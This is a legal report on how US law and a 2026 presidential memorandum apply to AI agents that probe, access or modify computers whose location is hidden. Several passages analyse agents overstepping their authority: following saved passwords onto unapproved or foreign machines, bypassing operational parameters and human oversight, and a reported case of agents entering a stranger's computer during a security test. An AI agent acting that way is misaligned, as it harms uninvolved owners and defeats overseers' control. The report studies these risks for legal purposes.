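# Legal authority for AI agents that act on computers whose location is unknown

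## Why an unknown location is a legal problem, and what AI agents add to it

Police investigators sometimes need to search a computer they can reach only over a network. They log in with a password they have obtained, or send it code that exploits a flaw, and copy what it holds. Lawyers call this a remote search. The power to carry one out comes from national law or a national court and normally ends at the national border, so investigators need to know which country the computer is in. Criminals have good tools for hiding its location. Investigators and criminals can now also use AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out its own steps on computers towards a goal someone gave it. An agent can test, enter and change machines faster than a person can look up where they are. Legislators and judges wrote the existing rules with human officers in mind, and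 it is largely unsettled how those rules apply to software that chooses its own steps.

### How a computer's location becomes unknown

Every device on the internet sends and receives traffic under a numerical IP address. Network operators hold these addresses in blocks, and several companies sell databases that match each block to a country and a city. But IP addresses are labels for routing traffic, and an operator can use its addresses wherever it has equipment.

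The databases are often wrong. *Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026) checked six of them against servers that network operators open to the public for testing connections, and whose locations the operators publish. For about 2,750 servers with addresses of the older type (IPv4), IPinfo's database had the right country 95.7% of the time, and the other five had it between 56% and 65% of the time. Leung and Gasser both work for IPinfo and used its measurements to remove servers with false locations, so the size of its lead deserves some caution. The low accuracy of the other five is the more useful finding for an investigator who has bought one of them.

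Reply times can be used to check where a server is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a server that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Repeating the measurement from several known places narrows the area. Using this method, Leung and Gasser found that nine of 18 providers listed at least one server in a place where it could not be. However, timing only locates the machine that replies, which may be a proxy for another machine.

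A virtual private network (VPN) is the most familiar stand-in. It sends the user's traffic encrypted to a server that the VPN company runs, and the traffic leaves under that server's address. The server may not be in the country the company advertises. Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026), in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, collected 221 exit addresses from four large VPN companies in spring 2025. In 24 cases a database contradicted the advertised country, and another 24 addresses failed a timing test from the advertised city. The tests were deliberately strict, so some of those 48 servers may have been where the companies said.

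Criminals combine these methods. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes chains of VPN servers and Tor relays, servers that criminals rent through several layers of sub-leases in different countries, and residential proxies. A residential proxy passes traffic through a device in somebody's home, which a criminal has rented or hijacked, so the address leads to a household that may know nothing about it. Up to about 65,000 users can also share one IPv4 address, and the port number that would tell them apart is usually not logged, according to Eurojust and Europol's *Common Challenges in Cybercrime* (2025).

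Tor goes further, because a server on it need not show an address at all. Tor is a network of relays that pass encrypted traffic along, so that no single relay holds the addresses of both ends. A website or a criminal's control server can run on it as an "onion service", and the Tor Project, the organisation behind the software, explains how a visitor reaches one:

1. The server connects to three relays, its introduction points, through chains of other relays that hide where it is.
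2. It publishes a signed list of those introduction points in a directory spread across the network.
3. The visitor fetches the list, picks one more relay as a meeting place, and sends word of it through an introduction point.
4. The server connects to the meeting place through a chain of its own.

The visitor and the server each choose three of the six relays that connect them, and the protocol does not use the server's IP address. The name the visitor types, a long string ending in .onion, is a cryptographic key and does not indicate a country.

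Someone who uses Tor or a VPN conceals their location, but cloud storage can create the same uncertainty without anyone trying to hide. Data can move to a data centre in another country, exist in several copies, or be scattered across services in different places. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and Europol, its police agency, point out that data can move between data centres in seconds, while a request for mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state asks another to gather evidence, can take months to answer. Their earlier review, *Common challenges in combating cybercrime* (2019), uses the term "loss of location" for cases where investigators cannot reasonably establish where the perpetrator, the equipment or the evidence is. In such cases it is often unclear which country has jurisdiction.

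### Probe, access, modify

The legal stakes also depend on what someone does to the computer. *Probing* a machine means testing it from outside, for example by sending a connection request to each of a server's numbered ports and noting which ones reply. *Accessing* it means getting in, as when an officer logs in with a suspect's password and reads the customer list. *Modifying* it means changing or deleting something on it, such as malware that a criminal installed.

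The lines between access, copying and alteration blur a little in practice. Getting into a machine tends to leave traces in its logs, and a remote search that depends on installing code alters the disk before it copies anything. The distinction is still worth keeping, because tools that alter or destroy data raise further concerns. For that reason, *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020), by the law professor Jennifer Daskal, covers only copying that leaves the data intact. The US government uses the term "network investigative technique" for code that makes a target computer reveal its address or other identifying data. Such code may send back only a line of text, but it still counts as access because it has to run on the machine.

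### The power that stops at the border

A state's jurisdiction is its legal power over people and events, and international lawyers divide it by function. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules, such as a law making it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to break into the country's banks. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of courts to try cases, including that of a foreign hacker whom police arrested at the airport. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to carry out official acts such as arrests and searches.

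A state can often regulate conduct abroad, and try people for it, if it has a real connection with that conduct. It normally cannot enforce its law abroad, because each state has sovereignty, the exclusive right to exercise public power on its own territory. The classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people on the Turkish ship, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the steamer docked in Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey had broken no rule by trying him. It also held that a state may not use its power "in any form" on foreign territory without a rule permitting it, and Daskal cites that passage for the modern bar on police work abroad. Turkey could try the officer because he had come to Turkey, but it could not have sent police to France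 to arrest him.

Consent removes the obstacle, whether a government gives it case by case or in a treaty. Without it, investigators who know that a computer is abroad generally have to ask for mutual legal assistance, even if they could reach the machine from their desks in a minute. (States disagree about whether an officer who never leaves the desk has acted abroad at all.)

### The circle

An officer who wants authority for a remote search has to say where the computer is. If it is in the judge's own district, the judge can usually authorize the search. If it is abroad, the officer needs another government's cooperation. If the location is concealed, the officer often cannot tell which applies without searching the computer, and that search is what needs authority. Bercovitz writes in *Law Enforcement Hacking* (2021) that the location of a search determines the reach of the power to conduct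 it, and that officers do not know the location beforehand.

In 2013, the FBI asked Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, for a warrant to install software on an intruder's computer without knowing where it was. The intruder had broken into a Texas man's email and used it to get into his bank account, and the only trace was an IP address that led to a foreign country. Courthouse News' *Sealed FBI Request to Hack Computer Denied* reports that Smith refused because the warrant involved two searches, one of the computer and one of the information on it, and nothing showed that either would take place in his district. He wrote that the government's reading of the law would let agents "roam the world in search of a container of contraband" as long as they opened it back home.

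The problem of an unknown location has partial solutions. A careless operator may let a server reveal its real address, for instance in an error message, and investigators can then locate it with a probe. A court can also treat the search as happening where the officer is. Some US judges accepted this argument from the government, but many others went by the location of the suspect's device. Or the law can drop the requirement that the location be known, as the United States did in 2016 when it amended Rule 41 of its criminal procedure rules to let judges issue warrants for computers at concealed locations. But a domestic rule settles only whether the search is allowed under domestic law. The computer may still turn out to be in another country, whose government could not be asked beforehand because nobody knew where the computer was.

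### What an agent changes

Officers using a conventional hacking tool have code that does one job, which they describe to a judge and then run unchanged on every target. An AI agent chooses each step based on the result of the last. It may find an open port, try a known flaw, get in, find a saved password for a second computer, and continue there. Within a few minutes, it has gone from probing to access, and from a computer named in the application to one nobody knew about, which may be in another country.

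AI agents make this problem worse because they work quickly and can act on many machines at once. A human investigator who comes across a second machine can stop and call a lawyer. An agent working on several hundred machines may raise the same legal question several hundred times in an afternoon.

An agent may also misjudge where it is. Computers inside an organisation use private addresses that thousands of other networks reuse, so no database can match those addresses to a country. From inside the network, a move from a company's office in Ohio to its office in Dublin can look the same as a move within one office. The agent can then only guess from clock settings, keyboard languages and machine names. Leung and Gasser found a router with "mct", the airport code for Muscat in Oman, in its name, but timing measurements placed it in North America. A human could make the same mistake, but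 would probably make it about one machine. An agent that relied on airport codes in names could repeat the error on every router of that company before anyone looked. On the other hand, software can check its location before every step and log the result, which few officers would have the patience to do.

It is unclear how much police already use AI in this way. In March 2026 Todd Hemmen, deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, spoke at a conference about "remote access operations", the bureau's term for hacking into a target. The technology news site 404 Media reported his remarks in *The FBI Is Using AI to Hack Targets*. Hemmen praised the speed of the "AI enabled attacks" that his side could conduct, and added that "autonomous isn't the right word". He described AI scanning large networks for weak points and helping to move from one position to another inside them, but gave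 no cases. The FBI's press office later said that he had been discussing "hypothetical FBI application of AI technology". 404 Media added this statement to the article and changed the headline to *The FBI Discusses the Potential to Use AI to Hack Targets*, leaving the rest unchanged. The statement is hard to reconcile with Hemmen's use of the present tense. However, neither version of the article identifies an operation, and his remark about autonomy suggests that he meant people directing AI tools. The episode therefore does not prove that the FBI has let an agent choose its own targets.

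Pressure to do so may grow because hackers are already automating their attacks. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

### Four situations

The same technical act has a different legal character depending on who stands behind the agent.

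When police officers use an AI agent under a warrant or some other legal power, the dispute is about which machines and acts that power covers and whether it applies across a border.

A contractor's agent belongs to a private firm that the police have hired. The firm may share the police's authority while it stays within the job it was hired to do, but someone has to establish whether the agent's act counts as the state's and, if it does not, what the firm's own staff are allowed to do.

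A company that has been attacked might want to use a private agent with no authority to strike back at the attacker's server. The obstacle is ordinary criminal law, which in the United States is chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against computer intrusion. Enforcement jurisdiction is hardly relevant because a company has none.

An agent that leaves its task is the oddest of the four. Its operator, the person or body that set it to work, gave it a lawful task, but it entered a stranger's computer, as OpenAI's agents did during a security test in July 2026. Neither the operator nor the developer chose the break-in. A police agent can also leave its task, by going beyond the machines in its warrant.

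### The 400 machines

An invented case can show how the law applies to these facts. A US federal police unit is investigating a gang that has infected 400 computers and uses them to send fraudulent emails. The computers receive commands from a control server that runs as an onion service. The unit has found the server's .onion name and a list of the 400 computers' IP addresses on a laptop it seized during an arrest.

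The unit wants to give an AI agent from a commercial developer two jobs. The first is to find the control server by probing it through Tor for a fault that exposes its address. If that failed, the agent would get into the server and make it report its location. The second job is to enter each of the 400 machines and delete the malicious program. The machines' owners are victims, most of whom do not know that anything is wrong, and none has agreed to let the police in.

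A commercial database places most of the 400 computers in the United States. Leung and Gasser studied servers, and household computers may be easier or harder to place. At the error rate of their best database, about 17 of the 400 entries would show the wrong country. At the error rates of the other five, between 140 and 175 would. The unit cannot tell which entries are wrong.

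## Establishing whose act it is and what authority could cover it

Legal authority to break into a computer always belongs to a person or an organisation, not to software. A machine's owner gives permission to a particular firm, a judge issues a warrant to officers, and US law exempts the work of certain government agencies from its ban on hacking. Before asking whether an AI agent's break-in was lawful, a reviewer therefore has to establish whose act it was.

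It can be difficult to establish whose act a break-in is, because several parties may contribute to it. For example, an officer writes the goal, a contractor operates the agent, and the AI model that picks each command runs on the developer's servers. In the United States the issue arises first under the CFAA, because most of what such an agent does inside a computer is a crime unless somebody had authorization for it.

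### What the CFAA forbids

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing it without authorization or by going beyond the access one has. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) separately makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command and so intentionally cause damage without authorization. Damage has a broad meaning in the statute: it covers altering or corrupting data, programs or systems, and also making them unavailable. An agent that gets into a criminal's server and copies a customer list falls under the ban on access. One that deletes a malicious program from a victim's laptop may also fall under the ban on damage, even if the victim would have welcomed the help.

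An unknown location does not take the agent outside the statute. The definition of a protected computer includes machines abroad whose use affects US commerce or communications, which describes a large share of the computers on the internet. The blogger cybersect puts it more bluntly in *Is this hack-back or cyber letters-of-marque?*, writing that hacking any computer is against the law, even a foreign one.

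Courts have been more lenient about probing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting data a website shows to everyone is not access "without authorization". On that reasoning, an agent that loads a public page or checks which of a server's ports reply probably does not violate the CFAA. It is less clear whether an agent violates it by sending a server malformed requests until the server leaks its real address, since the operator never meant to reveal that address. There are also legal risks outside the CFAA. LinkedIn later won a $500,000 consent judgment against hiQ, after the trial court found that hiQ had breached the site's user agreement.

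### Who accesses the computer when an agent does the work

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about shopping, the judges had to decide who "accesses" a computer when software carries out the steps.

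The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent that the court called the Assistant. If a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, for example, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for the next step. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

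On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is still running. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit case. Power Ventures had used Facebook accounts with the users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop, which the court held was unauthorized access. The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's injunction during the appeal and vacated it on August 4.

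The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the court read "whoever" as a person, citing a federal definition that lists individuals, companies and other organisations. The Assistant, "however advanced", was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the access had to be by either Perplexity or the user. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the site. The court disagreed, reasoning that the user accessed Amazon's computers because the user's browser contacted Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did.

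The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI browser. The earlier panel in *Power Ventures* had assumed that the company itself was accessing Facebook, and had focused on whether it had authorization.

The ruling has limits that matter for a police agent. It concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win, and Amazon's claims continue in the trial court, according to the legal technology company HaystackID. The court stated, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It also said the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

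By contrast, an officer might give a police agent a goal in the evening and read the log in the morning, without directing any of the steps in between. The agent might also run on a contractor's or developer's servers and connect to the target from there. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray think a court may reach a different result for an agent that contacts other people's servers directly.

The court's view that software is not a "whoever" should hold however independent agents become, because the definition it cited does not include software. Its view that the user does the accessing is less secure, because it depended on the agent working through the user's browser at the user's direction. If an officer launches an agent from a police computer against a server the officer picked, the officer is still the obvious person to treat as accessing the server. If a contractor's servers make the connection,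 the contractor may be accessing the target too, in which case it would need its own authority. When an agent enters a machine that nobody chose, there may be no person who accessed it intentionally, which would make it harder to hold anyone liable.

Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, adds that the opinion gives courts reason to look closely at what a provider does to help its users. He writes that the provider becomes the legally relevant actor past some point, which the court did not define. A police force cannot plan around an undefined point, but it can run the agent from its own computers, which makes it much harder to argue that somebody else did the accessing.

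### The owner's consent

Consent is the simplest authority and the only one that private parties can normally obtain for themselves. Companies rely on it when they hire testers to break into their networks. It can also help solve the location problem, since a person who lets the police into a home computer can usually tell them where it is.

It can be difficult to find the right person to ask for permission. In *Power Ventures*, users had willingly shared their passwords, but that did not help Power Ventures once Facebook objected. An account holder's permission may therefore not be enough when the computer's operator has refused. Rented servers raise the opposite problem, because the hosting company that owns the hardware may be willing to let the police in when the criminal renting it is not. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to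 a police search of a guest's room. A court might treat a hosting company the same way, at least for files that only the customer can open.

An agent may also treat having a password as having permission to use it. Suppose an owner has agreed to a clean-up of one laptop, and the agent finds a saved password there for an office server. The password will get it into the server, but the server may belong to the owner's employer, who has not agreed to anything. Most human officers would see that the owner's consent does not cover the server, but an agent that measures progress by how many machines it can reach might not, unless its operator had limited it to the laptop in advance.

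Consent can also cover only part of a machine. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to see. If the owner of an infected machine lets an agent into the system folders but not a mail folder, the agent exceeds its authorized access by opening the mail. If the agent copies a system log that it was free to read and the police later use the log for another purpose, the CFAA probably does not apply, although other law may.

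### Warrants and the exemption for government agencies

A suspect is unlikely to consent, so police usually need a warrant. Getting one for a computer at a concealed location has its own difficulties, and a warrant also limits who may carry out the search. Under 18 U.S.C. 3105, only an officer may serve a search warrant, though others may help at the officer's request, "he being present and acting in its execution." An officer who sits at a keyboard and starts a hacking tool fits that description. It is much less clear that an officer is present when a contractor's AI agent runs overnight on the contractor's own servers.

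Congress has never passed a general statute authorizing federal police to hack, but section 1030(f) of the CFAA exempts "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a US law enforcement agency, whether federal, state or local, or of a US intelligence agency. An FBI agent who hacks a server under a valid warrant therefore does not violate the CFAA.

The exemption covers only activity that is already lawfully authorized, so an agency still needs a separate legal basis, such as a warrant. It lifts only the CFAA's ban and leaves wiretap law, state hacking laws and the laws of other countries in place. It does not cover foreign police or companies that want to strike back at an attacker.

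No court has squarely decided how far the exemption covers private firms that hack on an agency's behalf, according to Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*. Aaron Cooper, a former Justice Department computer crime prosecutor, and Philip Chertoff write that courts have had no occasion to rule because police who took down botnets (networks of infected computers) or removed malware usually had a court's authorization or worked with foreign partners who acted in their own countries.

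The "activity of" an agency could naturally include work that it orders and supervises, because an agency can act only through people and often uses informants and contractors. The rule of lenity would also favour a contractor facing prosecution. But Congress named agencies and did not mention anyone working for them, and a broad reading would let an agency pass its exemption to any company it chose. The most likely test is control, since a firm that carries out an agency's detailed orders is easier to describe as part of the agency's activity than one that picks its own targets. That test would be awkward for AI agents, because people use them for their ability to make their own choices.

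### Contractors who hack for the government

The US government is building a program that depends on the exemption. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum on using private companies against foreign criminal groups that commit crimes by computer. It directs the National Coordination Center, part of the Department of Homeland Security, to set up a program for vetted US companies. The program has two directors, one from that department and one from the Justice Department, and the companies work under contract to one of the two departments.

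The memorandum provides for two kinds of operation. "Cyber surveillance operations" collect information without the target noticing, and by definition involve getting into systems without the owner's authorization. "Cyber effects operations" manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or the information on them. In this report's terms, the program covers both access and modification.

Before a company may act, the directors must review its proposal and give "written approval and direction". Every operation must take place on the government's behalf, under its supervision and existing legal powers. Cooper and Chertoff read these conditions as an attempt to bring the companies within section 1030(f). They find the arrangement closer to ordinary defence contracting than to "hack back", the idea that victims of hacking should be free to attack in return. A victim can still take part indirectly by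 passing information about its attackers to a participating company, which can then propose an operation.

The directors may not approve an operation with "critical outcomes", meaning one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that it is unclear whether anyone else in government could approve one. When a server's location is concealed, the directors can apply this bar only to what they know beforehand. A criminal's control software might be running on a hijacked hospital computer, for example, and switching it off could hurt patients. A company must notify the center immediately if it comes to reasonably believe that an approved operation may have a critical outcome, but the memorandum does not expressly require the company to stop while it waits for an answer.

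Targets must be foreign groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly run by one. The directors are to assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Cooper and Chertoff think the president's staff had in mind governments that use criminals as proxies, a connection that is hard to prove. The presumption makes operations easier to approve, but it also raises the chance of attacking a foreign government's people by mistake. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that poorly calibrated operations could escalate the campaigns that US adversaries run together with criminals. Jason Kikta of the software company Automox doubts that companies should be the ones identifying attackers. At a webinar described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), he called the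 idea that they would do it better than the National Security Agency "just farcical".

The presumption settles only whether a group has ties to a state, not whether the group is foreign, and a server behind Tor may provide no evidence of that. An agent could also find evidence of state ties itself, such as a ministry's instructions on a server that the directors believed was a gang's, and the group would then fall outside the program. The memorandum requires a framework to keep operations to proper targets but has no express rule for a discovery made during an operation.

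The two departments may give companies a financial reason to obey by requiring a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaches its contract. The requirement is optional, so the departments could also ask for nothing. Losing $1 million would hurt a small specialist firm far more than a large defence contractor, although the memorandum is meant to attract both.

### When the agent finds itself in a third country

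When a computer's location is unknown, the most important rule is the duty to stop. The directors must write procedures requiring a company that discovers activity "exceeding the parameters and restrictions" of its approval to stop the operation, carry out minimization and immediately notify the center, which notifies the Justice Department. The memorandum does not define minimization, which in US surveillance law means limiting how much information the government keeps and shares about people who were not targets.

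The memorandum illustrates this duty with the unintentional targeting of a US person, a computer in the United States, or a computer that a US person controls. These examples all protect Americans. They do not include a foreign civilian's computer abroad, such as a Brazilian dentist's computer in Brazil.

The examples follow the words "such as", so they do not limit the duty, and the dentist's computer could still trigger it, depending on what the directors had approved. Suppose an agent gets into a gang's server in Romania and uses a saved password to move on to a backup machine, which turns out to be in Brazil. If the approval covers one server in Romania, the company has exceeded it and must stop and report what happened. If the approval covers "the group's servers", the backup machine may fall within it, in which case the duty does not arise.

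Other parts of the memorandum offer some protection. The center must run the program in accordance with the international obligations of the United States, and the procedures must include a Justice Department review to ensure that any activity involving those obligations has the necessary authorization before the directors approve it. But that review happens too early to cover a location that the agent discovers during the operation. The chain of notification also ends at the Justice Department, and the memorandum doesn't mention telling the other country. A classified annex governs parts of the workflow and the choice of targets, and it may contain further rules.

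The directors could close most of this gap by making location one of the parameters. An approval might list the countries in which the agent may act and require it to stop if the computer is anywhere else or if it cannot tell where the computer is. For a server at a concealed location, the approval might cover only the step that reveals the address and leave the rest for a further approval. The memorandum neither prevents nor requires this.

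It is also unclear when the company has "discovered" the location. An agent might log a Brazilian address at two in the morning, and a person might read the log at nine. If the duty starts when an employee knows, the agent could work on the Brazilian computer for seven hours without putting the company in breach. If it starts when the agent records the address, the company has to build an automatic stop into the software, because no employee could react in time. The second reading fits the word "immediately" better.

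### When the agent goes beyond its approval

The memorandum does not mention AI or exclude AI agents. It instructs the National Coordination Center to use automation to "streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". *License to Hack*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reads this as encouraging automation and warns that AI agents make companies more likely to exceed what the directors approved. But the instruction is addressed to the center and may mean little more than faster paperwork. The approval requirement is compatible with using an agent, because the directors approve an operation as a whole and need not approve each command.

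The harder objection concerns discretion. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's Cybersecurity Unit, said at the webinar where Kikta spoke that the memorandum creates no new authority and cannot override the CFAA. He said companies must follow the government's directions and exercise no discretion if they are to be protected. Taken literally, that would exclude any AI agent, since agents choose their own steps. It would also exclude most human contractors, who have to decide which flaw to try first. A more workable rule would let the contractor choose the method and have the government choose the machines and decide whether to read, change or delete data. An agent could meet that standard if it could not expand its own list of permitted machines and kinds of action.

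An agent that adds to its list is in a much weaker position. Cooper and Chertoff argue that agents that bypass their operational parameters, guardrails or human oversight are by definition outside government supervision. The company would then struggle to rely on section 1030(f), because the activity would no longer be lawfully authorized and arguably no longer the agency's, though a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

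Civil claims are a separate risk. Contractors have sometimes escaped state-law injury claims because they were following government instructions. Cooper and Chertoff describe the Supreme Court's recent decision in *Hencely v. Fluor* as ruling out that immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. In that case, a soldier sued Fluor over injuries from a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan, carried out by an employee of one of the company's subcontractors. By the same logic, a company whose agent wrecked a stranger's server could not defend itself by pointing to an approval for a different server.

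The company's staff could also face state criminal charges. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court freed a federal marshal whom California had charged with murder for shooting a man who attacked a Supreme Court justice. This immunity protects federal officers doing their federal duty, but it is unclear whether it extends to private contractors. Cooper and Chertoff write that there is no such immunity against federal charges, so a company would want protection in its contract or a side letter.

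Bailey pointed out that some laws let service providers take steps to protect themselves, but that a provider can lose those powers when it acts as the government's proxy, because constitutional limits on searches then apply. The government also cannot protect anyone from another country's criminal or civil law. He said companies are "buying a lot of risk without much protection".

The government control that helps a company under US law can also make the United States responsible for what the company does. International law generally treats conduct as a state's own if the state directs or controls it, and the memorandum requires "complete oversight and control". If an approved operation turns out to have entered a computer in Brazil, the United States could hardly tell Brazil that a private company was responsible.

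### Whether the operating procedures exist

The directors had 60 days, until October 11, 2026, to write the program's operating procedures, and no operation may go ahead without them. In August, ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* reported that the program had not publicly begun operating. Four days after the deadline, the government was still finding people to lead it, and payment and the protections for companies were unresolved, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

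No version of the procedures appears to be public as of early December 2026. They may nonetheless exist, since the memorandum does not require the directors to publish them and parts of them must follow the classified annex. Their terms on AI are therefore unknown, including whether an agent may choose its own steps. The directors must also report to White House officials on the program's status by February 8, 2027, but that report need not become public.

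Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at firms able to work at scale to avoid operations with such ill-defined legal and operational risks. If he is right, smaller specialists would do more of the work, and they have the most to gain from replacing staff with agents.

Even if the program were running, it would give little help to the police unit with the 400 infected machines. Most of the machines seem to be in the United States and belong to victims, and the memorandum's examples would require a company that entered such machines by accident to stop and report it. The unit also does not know that the gang is foreign. It could ask the victims for consent, but it has only their IP addresses. The gang will not consent to a search of its server, so the remaining option is a warrant. If the unit runs the agent from its own computers and stays within the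 warrant, it has a good argument that the access is its own and that section 1030(f) covers it. If the developer's servers make the connections, the developer needs the exemption too, and no court has yet extended it to a private company.

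## Getting a US warrant for a computer that cannot be located

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a judge may issue a search warrant only on probable cause, and the warrant must describe the place officers will search and the things they will seize. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure sets the procedure, including which judge may issue the warrant. Until December 2016, that was nearly always a judge in the district where the property was located, so an officer who did not know which of the 94 federal districts a computer was in usually could not find a judge with authority to issue the warrant.

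The FBI still hacked computers under warrants. It has used malware since at least 2002, according to a guide for defence lawyers from the ACLU (2017), a civil liberties organisation. In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in Washington state approved software to trace whoever was emailing bomb threats to a high school. But when Judge Stephen Smith in Houston considered such a warrant in 2013, he could find no published opinion on whether Rule 41 allowed it.

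### The Texas order

In the application that Smith refused, the FBI sought much more than the computer's location. According to his order, *In re Warrant to Search a Target Computer at Premises Unknown* (2013), the FBI's software would have copied the computer's browsing history, emails, chat logs, photographs and saved passwords. For 30 days it would also have reported the computer's coordinates and photographed whoever sat in front of it.

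Rule 41 then gave judges five territorial grounds for a warrant, and Smith found that none applied. The government relied on the ordinary ground, which covered property inside the district, because its agents would first examine the data in Houston. Another ground covered movable property outside the district, but only if it had been inside when the judge issued the warrant. The terrorism ground did not apply to a bank fraud, and nothing suggested that the computer was in a US territory or embassy. The tracking-device ground came closest, because Smith thought that software reporting coordinates could plausibly count as a tracking device. But officers had to install such a device inside the judge's district, and this computer could have been "anywhere on the planet".

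Smith also found that the application failed the Fourth Amendment's particularity requirement, under which a warrant must describe its target specifically. He assumed that the FBI would reach the computer through an email address the intruders had set up to look like the victim's. He asked what would happen if the intruders checked that account in a public library, if relatives used the same computer, or if the software passed through other people's machines on the way. The FBI agent stated in a sworn affidavit that the installation method was "designed to ensure" that only the criminals would be exposed to it, but did not describe the method.

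The camera had to meet stricter conditions, which the federal appeals court for Texas had borrowed from the Wiretap Act, the statute on intercepting private communications. Officers must show that other methods have failed or probably would fail, describe specifically what they want to capture, limit what they collect, and stop within 30 days unless a judge extends the time. Smith found the application inadequate on alternatives and on limiting collection. He wrote that the government could not claim other methods would probably fail when the same FBI agent had just sworn, in a request for the email provider's records, that those records would probably reveal who the intruders were and where.

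An order by one magistrate judge does not bind other judges. Smith also left open the possibility of such warrants in the future, suggesting that there might be good reason to update the rule's territorial limits.

### Playpen

In February 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a Tor onion service for sharing images of child sexual abuse. It ran the site on its own servers in Newington, Virginia, from February 20 to March 4, according to court papers quoted in *Large-Scale FBI Hacking* (Schneier, 2016). Visitors downloaded thousands of images in that time, which the EFF, a digital rights group, gives as one reason the operation was controversial. The FBI used the site to send visitors a network investigative technique that made their computers report their real IP addresses.

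A single warrant, signed by a magistrate judge in Virginia, covered the computer of anyone who logged in to the site. Early reports said the operation had identified about 1,300 addresses. Motherboard's *FBI Hacked Over 8000 Computers in 120 Countries Based on One Warrant* later gave a much higher figure, taken from a court hearing transcript. Silicon UK reported that Colin Fieman, a federal public defender, put the total at about 8,700 computers and said the operation had led to at least 1,152 investigations and about 214 arrests.

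The warrant had the territorial defect Smith had identified, because the FBI's server was in the judge's district but nearly all the computers searched were outside it. The government argued that the code was a tracking device because each user had made a virtual trip to Virginia and picked it up there. Some trial judges accepted this argument, but the federal appeals courts for the Third, Eighth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits rejected it. They held that the code had searched each computer at the computer's own location, so the Virginia judge had exceeded her authority, but they still let prosecutors use the evidence.

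Some judges doubted that the FBI had needed a warrant, since internet users reveal their IP addresses to every site they visit. Judge David Alan Ezra in Texas disagreed and ruled that the hacking was a search, according to ITPro's *FBI needs a warrant to hack your computer, judge rules*. His view is the safer one for officers to follow, because Tor users try to hide their IP addresses and the FBI got them by running code on private computers.

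### Rule 41(b)(6)(A)

Five months after Smith's order, the Justice Department proposed changing Rule 41, according to Lerner. The proposal went to a committee of judges and lawyers that drafts amendments to the criminal rules. The committee received 44 written comments and heard eight witnesses, then approved the change in March 2015 with one member dissenting (Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules, 2015). The amendment took effect on December 1, 2016, while the Playpen cases were still in the courts.

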